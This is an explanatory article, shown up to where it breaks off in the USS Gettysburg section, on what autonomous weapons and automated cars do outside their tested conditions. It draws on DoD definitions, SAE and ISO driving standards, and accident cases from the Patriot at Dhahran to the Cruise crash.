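# Weapons that hold fire or change mode outside their validated conditions

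## What does it mean for a weapon to leave its validated conditions?

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some of these weapons find targets with a recognizer, a model trained on example images to distinguish targets, such as armoured vehicles, from everything else in a camera's view. Before a military fields the weapon, engineers test it in particular light, weather and terrain to measure its error rate. The weapon's validated conditions are the range of circumstances in which it performed acceptably in those tests. Outside that range, the recognizer still produces answers, but nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

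A designer therefore has to decide in advance what the weapon will do when fog comes in, dusk falls, or a unit carries it from farmland into desert. Militaries and manufacturers have published little about how they handle this in weapons with learned recognizers. Most of the public evidence comes from accident reports and from related work on older munitions, aviation, automated driving and machine learning theory.

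### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Much of the public debate uses definitions from the US military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets Pentagon policy on such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. On that wording, an operator who sends a munition against a particular formation of enemy tanks is using it semi-autonomously, but would be using it autonomously if it could attack any tank of that model in the valley. If a weapon needs no input to carry out an attack but a person can step in and stop it, the Department of Defense classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

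A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, choose when to fire, or home in on a target after launch, so long as the operator chooses what to attack. A recognizer can therefore go wrong in a semi-autonomous weapon as well as in an autonomous one. For example, the operator may pick the right tank, but the recognizer may still steer the munition to the tractor beside it.

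The United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons uses similar language. A December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group's chair has since told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the final wording may differ from the draft. The American definitions are also under revision. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The memorandum allowed 90 days, but no new text seems to have come out by early December.

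Real weapons can be hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives several examples, most of them loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead, circle over an area until a target appears, and then dive into it. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys radar emitters by itself and arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The Russian V2U arguably does too, if reports are right that it can use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous largely because its makers and users have chosen to operate it that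 way.

The classification can also become unclear during a flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers what it attacks.

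### What a test can measure

Some autonomous weapons use fixed rules rather than a learned recognizer. *Limits on autonomy in weapon systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes these rule-based systems, in which designers fix the possible inputs and outputs in the form "if x happens, do y". Anti-radiation missiles, which attack radars and jammers, are a simple example. In general, they lock onto the strongest radio source within a cone ahead of them and cannot distinguish a military emitter from a civilian one. Anyone who knows this rule can predict what such a missile will do near a civilian airport without test-firing one there.

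Nobody writes a rule of that sort for a learned recognizer. Engineers collect images, label the vehicles in them, and run a procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model's answers match the labels. The weights then do the work of the rule, but a person cannot read them and see what the model relies on. It may rely on the shape of a hull. It may also rely on the hard shadow that a vehicle throws at midday, which served perfectly well in training and disappears in fog. Engineers can freeze the weights before the weapon enters service, so that the same image always yields the same answer, and this still does not let them foresee the answer to an image unlike any they have tried. (Some designs would go on learning after activation; SIPRI reports that critics call these "unpredictable by design".)

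Testing fills part of the gap, and simple arithmetic shows which part. Suppose a share p₁ of the trials takes place in one set of conditions, where the recognizer's true error rate is e₁, a share p₂ in another, where the rate is e₂, and so on. The error rate that the tests can be expected to find is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

If no trial takes place in fog, the weapon's error rate in fog has no effect on the test result. That rate could be 1% or 90%, and the result would be the same. More trials in other conditions do not help. After 3,000 daylight trials without a mistake, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about one in a thousand in similar conditions, but those trials set no bound on the error rate in fog.

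This argument is one of principle and has limits. A recognizer that works at 3 km visibility will probably work at 2.9 km, and it may even work in thick haze. Its performance outside the tested conditions is unknown, but not necessarily bad.

The reliability of simpler weapons also depends on context. The ethics essay *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which may jam less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and less often in a swamp than in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour. The essay concludes that a weapon can be called reliable only for a given task, place and user. It also defends opaque systems, arguing that handlers can rely on combat dogs even though the dogs are opaque.

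That defence holds only for conditions in which people have already watched the dog, or the recognizer, at work. The rifle comparison also fails in two other ways. First, a soldier notices a jam at once, but a recognizer that can only answer "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" will give one of those answers even for an image of pure fog, and the answer may not look odd. Second, the essay relies heavily on competent users, such as the marine who keeps clearing sand from the breech, but there may be nobody in a position to do the equivalent once a munition has left its launcher. SIPRI points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know at activation exactly what it will strike, when, or in what surroundings.

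### A notional munition

In an invented example, a loitering munition searches for military vehicles. Its engineers tested the recognizer in daylight, with visibility above 3 km, over temperate terrain, and found its performance acceptable, so those conditions are its limits. In service the munition meets 1,000 engagement opportunities, of which 100 fall outside the limits because of dusk, haze or desert ground. The recognizer picks a wrong object in 20 of those 100 and, for simplicity, in none of the 900 inside the limits.

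| Conditions | Opportunities | Right object | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the limits | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Outside the limits | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |

Suppose a munition's recognizer has an error rate of zero in testing, 2% across the munition's whole service, and 20% outside its validated conditions. These numbers are invented, and no real recognizer is perfect under any conditions. A commander who had only the test report would know the first figure but could not work out the other two.

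### Broken, outside its limits, or simply wrong

The Department of Defense uses "failure" for any loss of intended function or inability to perform as intended. The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. That breadth makes sense for a policy that aims to prevent attacks on the wrong people or objects, whatever the cause. But a designer has to distinguish between the causes, because they call for different remedies.

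Sometimes a component breaks, as when the munition's lens cracks or a cable works loose. The part no longer meets its specification. A built-in test can often find the fault, and a technician can replace the part.

When haze cuts visibility to 2 km, the camera, processor and recognizer still work as designed, and each will pass a built-in test. Only the air between the camera and the ground has changed, so detecting the problem requires measuring the surroundings. A monitor is a separate function that does this by checking whether conditions are still within the stated limits. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes a similar case, in which an anti-radiation missile homes on a civilian transmitter in a mixed area. It says the missile has "predictably" misbehaved, rather than gone rogue, because somebody negligently used it where it did not belong. Negligence is a better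 explanation when a weapon was in the wrong place from the start than when haze arrives half an hour after launch. SIPRI stresses that the facts on which a user relied can change between programming and activation, and again between activation and attack.

A weapon can also misidentify a target without leaving its validated conditions. Its recognizer will occasionally label a combine harvester as an armoured vehicle at noon, in clear air, over temperate farmland. Testing has already measured the rate of such errors in those conditions, and whoever approved the weapon accepted it. A monitor that tracks light, visibility and terrain can't catch these errors, because all three are within limits. Only a better recognizer, or a further check on each target, would lower the error rate.

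These cases can be hard to tell apart. Sand that scours a lens damages a component, but it affects the image much as haze does. A decoy takes the recognizer outside its validated conditions if the engineers didn't test the recognizer against decoys of that type. The stated limits can also omit a relevant condition. Snow on the ground can create glare that hinders optical sensors, yet a snowfield in bright sun, with 10 km visibility, in a temperate country, satisfies all three of the notional munition's limits. If the engineers never tested over snow, the munition has left its validated conditions and its monitor won't detect this.

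### Four responses and two errors

Once a monitor has registered an exceeded limit, a designer can choose among four broad responses.

- **Hold fire.** An automatic block, or engagement inhibition, stops the weapon from attacking while the limit remains exceeded.
- **Revert to operator designation.** The weapon attacks only what a person picks out for it, which turns an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one for as long as the condition lasts. This is a degraded mode, a reduced way of operating that the weapon falls back to.
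- **Loiter or return.** The weapon stays in the air and waits for conditions to improve, or flies back to where someone can recover it.
- **Self-neutralize.** The munition makes itself harmless by self-destructing, disarming or running down its power.

These responses can follow one another. A munition might hold fire, loiter while it signals for an operator, and disarm itself when its battery runs low. Holding fire doesn't settle what happens to a munition that is still armed and in flight. A car mostly avoids this problem because it can usually stop at the roadside and reach what engineers of automated driving call a minimal risk condition.

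None of the four is unusual. According to SIPRI, some existing autonomous weapons deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct in situations beyond what their programming allows, and robotic sentry guns pass the decision to fire to a human command centre once they detect a target. But it is much easier to check a boundary on a map or a time limit than to check whether a recognizer still works.

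Any rule for choosing among the responses can err in two ways. False inhibition means holding fire when the engagement would have been sound. The target escapes, and anyone the weapon was protecting remains exposed. The Department of Defense clearly has this risk in mind, since its definition of failure adds that minimizing failure does not mean never engaging targets. Silent operation means continuing to operate outside validated conditions without blocking, changing mode or warning anyone. It often does no visible harm. In the notional example, four out of five attacks outside the limits still hit the right object, and a unit that had seen a few of them might reasonably conclude that the limits were too cautious.

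Without a monitor, the notional munition operates on all 100 occasions outside its limits, gives no sign that it is outside them, and attacks the wrong object 20 times. A monitor that holds fire on all 100 occasions prevents those 20 wrong attacks but also prevents 80 correct ones. More accurate sensors for light, visibility and terrain would not improve these figures, because the limits mark where testing stopped, and the recognizer may still work beyond them.

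## How does the minimal risk condition work in automated driving?

Developers of automated cars face much the same question as the designer of the notional munition, for example when snow starts to fall on a car designed for dry roads. The car industry has published standard terms and manoeuvres for this situation. Companies have used them on public roads, where two failures in San Francisco exposed weaknesses that a weapon designer would also have to address.

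### From the design domain to a stop

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. It divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At levels 1 and 2, a person supervises the software and remains the driver. From level 3 up, the software does all the steering, braking and road monitoring while it is active. Levels 3 and 4 matter most here because their systems work only under stated conditions.

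Those conditions are the system's operational design domain, or ODD. They can include weather, time of day, location, speed and type of road. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. An ODD differs slightly from validated conditions because it consists of the conditions the developer designed the system for, which may not be the ones the developer tested. A careful developer will make the two match, but J3016 doesn't require this because it only defines terms.

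Normal operation can end because something breaks, such as a radar sensor, or because the vehicle leaves its ODD, as when dusk falls on the military base. The fallback is the response to either event. A person may take the wheel and continue the trip. If the trip can't or shouldn't continue, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

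A driving system does not have to start the fallback when its required conditions lapse briefly. Suppose its ODD requires visible lane markings, and the car reaches a short stretch where they have worn away. The system can keep driving for a while by using a digital map or following the car in front. If the markings stay hidden for longer, it requests that a person take over. Under J3016, the driving system determines when such a change calls for a fallback, so a system that estimates its surroundings poorly may start one late.

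The levels differ in who has to act. A level 3 system relies on a "fallback-ready user", a person who need not watch the road but must be able to respond to an alert. After the alert, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user then takes over or, if necessary, brings the car to a minimal risk condition. Some level 3 systems can reach that condition themselves when, for example, the road has a clear shoulder, but their developers don't promise it in every case. If the user never responds, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path.

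At level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. The developer may prevent passengers from taking over if that would make a crash more likely. A munition that reverts to operator designation depends on a person, much as a level 3 car does, while one that disarms itself is closer to level 4.

SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and a system may have one without the other. It also allows a system to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback, perhaps at reduced speed. This is hard to avoid, because a car that meets unexpected snow still has to drive through it to reach the shoulder, even if it wasn't designed to drive in snow.

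### Where the car stops

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), is the standard for the manoeuvre that takes a car to its minimal risk condition. In a straight stop, the simplest type, the car slows to a halt along a straight path. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane. A car that can no longer detect the lane markings may only be able to make a straight stop, which works badly on a bend. The standard also lists a road-shoulder stop, in which the car leaves the traffic altogether, but Part 1 sets detailed requirements only for the two simpler types. J3016 mentions a more ambitious option, in which the vehicle drives itself back to its depot.

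ISO describes the manoeuvre as a last resort. It should aim for the safest stop the car can achieve, not the quickest, and it may break traffic rules. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system can't return to normal driving by itself. This rule is stricter than an engagement inhibition that lifts as soon as the air clears. A munition with such an inhibition could switch back and forth many times in patchy haze, and each return to normal operation would depend on the monitor being right.

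The standard covers what a car does after the decision to stop, but not how the system detects that it needs to stop or decides to start the manoeuvre. ISO explains that it left these out because there are many possible triggers and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Acting on the decision is probably the easier half of the problem, both for cars and for weapons with a learned recognizer.

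Regulators have since changed the name. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved common rules for automated driving, which require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). A late amendment to the new regulation replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The new term is more accurate, because a "minimal risk condition" was never guaranteed to be minimal risk in any objective sense, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a paper on the first of the two San Francisco failures.

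Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the parties do. The regulation sorts systems by whether they need a fallback user, a distinction explained in *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the parallel global rules by the vendor AUTOCRYPT. If a required fallback user doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

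The rules set out when a car must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how it should do so or where it should stop. Draft guidance fills some of this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it may also switch on its hazard lights. The examples of where it could stop include the shoulder, off the highway, the nearest parking space and its own lane. The World Forum, which approved the regulation, may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

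In April 2026 SAE International noted that the reporting rules require manufacturers to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a case in which the car reached one in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car that stopped in the middle of a junction would count as having reached the condition, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to report it under that item. British officials seem to think the concept needs more work. In September 2026 they submitted a paper on its open questions, which include its definition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary.

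### Should there be a minimum standard for stopping?

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for several years that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith distinguishes two meanings that engineers tend to give the term. The "attainable" condition is the best state that the driving system can reach, given its own limitations, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The "expected" condition is the state that a properly working system ought to reach in that vehicle and on that road, whatever the actual system's limitations.

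Smith's examples show when the difference matters. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in its lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a sudden blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that the system needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do even though the wheels, brakes and road are all fine. On Smith's account, the expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, so this should count as a failure, though perhaps a forgivable one.

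Without such a minimum standard, the definition of level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach at the time, every system that can stop always reaches it. A system that can only brake in its lane would qualify as level 4, even though engineers have long used such a system as their standard example of level 3. Smith proposes expecting the system to stop outside the active lanes unless the road or the vehicle, apart from its driving system, makes that impossible.

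Smith concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, since a brake actuator, for instance, might belong to either. The difficulty seems manageable, because J3016 already uses the same boundary to separate the driving system's fallback from the vehicle's own emergency stop. China has adopted something close to Smith's minimum requirement. Its mandatory standard of July 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it, requires level 3 systems to try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and allows a stop in the lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This exception looks wider than Smith's, because the severe failure could be in the driving system itself.

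Smith's argument also applies to weapons. If a designer defines the safe response as whatever a munition can still do once its camera is useless, then any response will count as safe, regardless of where the munition lands.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Moving out of traffic is safer than stopping in it only if the car's software has a roughly correct model of the scene. On the evening of 2 October 2023, the model in a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was badly wrong. Koopman reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, and recommends assuming that both present the company as favorably as possible.

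The taxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour and knocked her back into the taxi's lane.

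The taxi's software had tracked the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision. Its tracking of her had become intermittent by the time she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the taxi struck her. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The software sent the braking command half a second later, in response to an unidentified object in the road, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

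If the taxi had stayed there, this would have been an ordinary in-lane stop. But its collision-detection system had wrongly recorded a side impact, after which it can make sense to move out of the way of other traffic. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off towards the side of the road to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Remote assistance staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, after the pullover had begun.

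The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement and made the left front wheel spin. The wheel spin caused the software to switch to a degraded mode, which gradually stopped the taxi 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the dragging might have gone on for as much as 100 feet. The software never recognized that a person was under the car, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

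The technical investigation identified no hardware or software failure. In the terms used earlier for the munition, nothing had broken. The fallback went wrong because it acted on the same false picture of the world that had contributed to the crash. Anything that makes a system need its fallback may also have corrupted the information on which the fallback relies, and a fallback that involves further movement has more opportunity to do harm with bad information than one that involves staying put. The check that helped was a crude one. It responded to the motion of a wheel and didn't require the software to recognize a pedestrian. (Whether a weapon's monitor shares its recognizer's errors is a question for a later section.)

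The crash also complicates Smith's proposal. The taxi's steering and brakes worked and the road was passable, so software that had not detected the woman would determine that the floor required it to pull over. Smith could reply that a person under the wheels is part of the driving environment and rules out moving. That is surely right, but a rule with this exception helps only if the system can detect when it applies.

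Koopman draws a more cautious rule from the case, that a car should not move after a collision until its system has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath. A short wait for remote assistance is worth some disruption to traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have chosen otherwise partly because the city had heavily criticized the company for cars that stalled and blocked streets. If so, they reduced a frequent, visible problem and accepted the risk of a rarer, much worse one. California suspended Cruise's permits that October, largely because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles and later cut its workforce by 24%.

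### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A car that stops to wait for remote assistance can obstruct traffic. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's automated driving company, stopped in junctions and active traffic lanes. Smith quotes the company's explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request confirmation from a remote worker that they are making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and some answers came too late to prevent the cars from adding to the congestion.

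Remote assistance of this kind is an ordinary part of level 4 driving. The person gives advice, and the system still does the driving. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras and tells it that the object is an empty bag. This works well when requests are rare and come at different times.

Remote assistance can quickly become overloaded. In a hypothetical example, ten assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day five requests arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait. During a blackout the rate rises sixfold, to 30 a minute. The queue then grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 200 after 20 minutes. If the assistants answer in order, the next car to ask will wait ten minutes, which is long enough to block a junction. In reality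 the blocked cars may also obstruct others, which may then have to ask for help.

Smith raised other possible explanations. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, or the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice. Smith also suspected that companies sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which could cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account best fits a problem of capacity or sorting, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how reliable the cars were, because it leaves out how many cars stalled and for how long.

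Pausing at a dark junction to ask for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car. It became harmful because the outage gave many cars the same reason to pause at once. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, each of which spends 1% of its time stopped and waiting for help. If they stop for unrelated reasons, about five will be waiting at any moment, and the chance of finding 20 or more is below one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when a single event affects them all. Even a thorough test won't reveal the problem if it examines one car at a time.

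Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Returning to the argument about a floor, Smith adds that a car is arguably only level 3, whatever its developer calls it, if it pauses in an active lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not pause.

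Planning for the fleet would mean deciding what a car does when its request for remote support goes unanswered. It could wait for a fixed time and then pull over, or cross the junction slowly under the four-way-stop rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials suggested in October 2026 that regulators might develop requirements for cases in which the remote support a system expects does not arrive. Munitions of the same design flying into the same fog would probably also send their requests together, and unlike parked cars they could not wait indefinitely for an answer.

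## What has happened when weapons fired, or held fire, outside tested conditions?

There seems to be no public official report on an accident in which a learned recognizer was used outside its validated conditions. The closest evidence comes from air defence, where software has for decades classified radar tracks by fixed rules and given its crew a minute or so to object. In most of the cases below, a person made the final decision to fire, so we can learn little from them about how an autonomous weapon would choose a target, but a good deal about what happens when conditions change and nothing warns the crew.

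### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

Engineers designed the Patriot, the US Army's mobile air defence system, for use in Europe. They expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to run for only a few hours in one place, according to the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry for Congress. In the Gulf War the Army used it against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly much faster, and generally kept it in fixed positions. By 25 February 1991, one battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours.

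When the radar detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the software calculated where the object should appear next and searched only that region, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the software classified it as a Scud. The calculation used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moved the gate.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert for the calculation. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. Each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. With 36,000 ticks in an hour, the loss over 100 hours was

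100 × 36,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The General Accounting Office worked out how far this moved the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. The same inquiry elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last distance about 575 metres. Either shift is several times what the system could tolerate.

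Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli recordings that it could have used to calculate when the Patriot would fail. In these recordings, the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours, or 2.5% an hour. A Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, which would take about 20 hours at that rate. Army officials didn't do this calculation, and they thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time.

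They did correct the software, and on 21 February they told users that very long run times could shift the range gate, without saying how long was too long. Nothing in the General Accounting Office's account suggests that the battery warned its crew. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), an internet post from the time, relays a magazine report that the Scud never appeared on the crew's display. That report blamed the missile's unusual speed rather than the clock. The General Accounting Office is more reliable on the cause because its investigators checked the Army's analysis against the program code.

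The battery never engaged the Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

A limit on the number of hours since the last restart would have revealed the problem, and a simple counter could have measured those hours. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken up at most 90 seconds in 28,800, or 0.3% of the time, and the six batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports could have restarted at different times.

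The battery at Dhahran kept operating without warning of its fault, which left people undefended. Blocking it from firing after 20 hours would also have left them undefended. A warning followed by a restart would have solved the problem, but that remedy works only for a weapon that can safely be off for a minute and a half.

### The Patriot and allied aircraft, 2003

The Army had improved the Patriot by the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the units also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

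Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. To avoid hitting friendly aircraft, crews relied on identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for an automatic reply. This equipment had proved inadequate in exercises. In a 2003 briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that too small a share of aircraft were positively identified in earlier tests in the region. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had ever put enough effort into fixing the problem.

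In Iraq, Patriot units faced few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, the reverse of what their procedures assumed. Over 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. At that volume, even a system that mislabels a friendly aircraft only once per million sightings would make two such errors, on average, in two million sightings. A test with 10,000 friendly passes would have a 99% chance of missing the flaw.

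The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of Britain's investigation into the first shootdown. On 22 March a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The nearby Patriot battery was operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its battalion but still with a crew. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for one of the two IFF modes it might have used. The Tornado's descent met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide rather than just those Iraq was known to have.

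The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated it by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and according to FlightGlobal they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

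Equipment in the aircraft had also failed without warning. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that certain power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The Royal Air Force had procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure. The reviewing commander recommended modifying the installation so that every type of failure triggered a warning.

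In early April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

In the Tornado case, the battery lacked IFF codes and a direct data link to its battalion, both of which were easy to check. Software could have blocked the most automatic mode until both were in place. The over-broad classification rule is a harder problem, because no sensor measures whether a rule suits the theatre. But the operation's planners knew roughly how many friendly aircraft would fly each day, and could have compared that number with the threat for which the procedures were written.

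The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That seems right but incomplete, because people approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, and they relied on the same wrong label as the software.

### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The fullest outside account is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a team that relied partly on classified intelligence. The team distrusted much of Iran's explanation and stressed that only Iran had full access to the evidence.

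The unit was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. According to the Canadian team, a trained operator using such a system in good condition should be able to distinguish a cruise missile from a large airliner. The display is accurate only if the crew has aligned the system with north. The system normally works as part of a network in which a command centre helps to identify targets.

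A few hours before the flight, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces. It expected a counterattack, so it put its air defences on high alert and moved units close to Tehran's international airport, but it kept the airspace open. Iran's final report says that the crew moved this unit 100 metres at 04:54 and left it misaligned by 105 degrees. Its earlier *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation* gave 107 degrees. The Canadian team accepted that a misalignment was likely but questioned whether the move caused it, since a short move under the vehicle's own power doesn't usually require recalibration.

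An error of this kind rotates every target on the display by the same angle, so the display would still have looked orderly. The airport lay to the southeast, at a bearing of roughly 135 degrees. Adding 105 degrees gives 240, a little west of southwest, so an airliner climbing away from the airport would have seemed to be approaching from the direction of Iraq.

According to Janes, the crew tried to notify the coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but Iran's investigators found that the message never arrived. The operator fired without receiving a reply. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752* quotes the Iranian procedure, which forbids operators to fire if they cannot reach the centre and have received no order to fire. The rules already required the operator to hold fire when the link was lost, but the equipment evidently did not enforce this.

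A firing circuit that worked only while the communications link was up would have enforced the rule. But any unit whose link failed during a real attack would then be unable to defend anything, and links are most likely to fail when everyone needs them at once. Iranian officers suggested that the command system may have been overloaded that night, and the Canadian team thought this consistent with its own assessment. Waymo's remote assistance had a similar problem in San Francisco.

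An independent compass or satellite reading of the vehicle's heading would have exposed the misalignment, and so would ordinary air traffic. Nine other flights had left the airport earlier that day, four of them after 04:54. Their identities, departure point and departure times were known, and each would probably have appeared on the display about 105 degrees from its true bearing. The Canadian team concluded that the unit's immediate commanders very likely missed several chances to notice the misalignment. Comparing the display with a few known objects takes little effort and can reveal an error even when no one knows its cause.

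### The USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

The US Navy investigated the most recent case, in which the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024 (Greenwich time). The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

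The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the carrier group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Joint training had also been short. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that one officer told investigators the group never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

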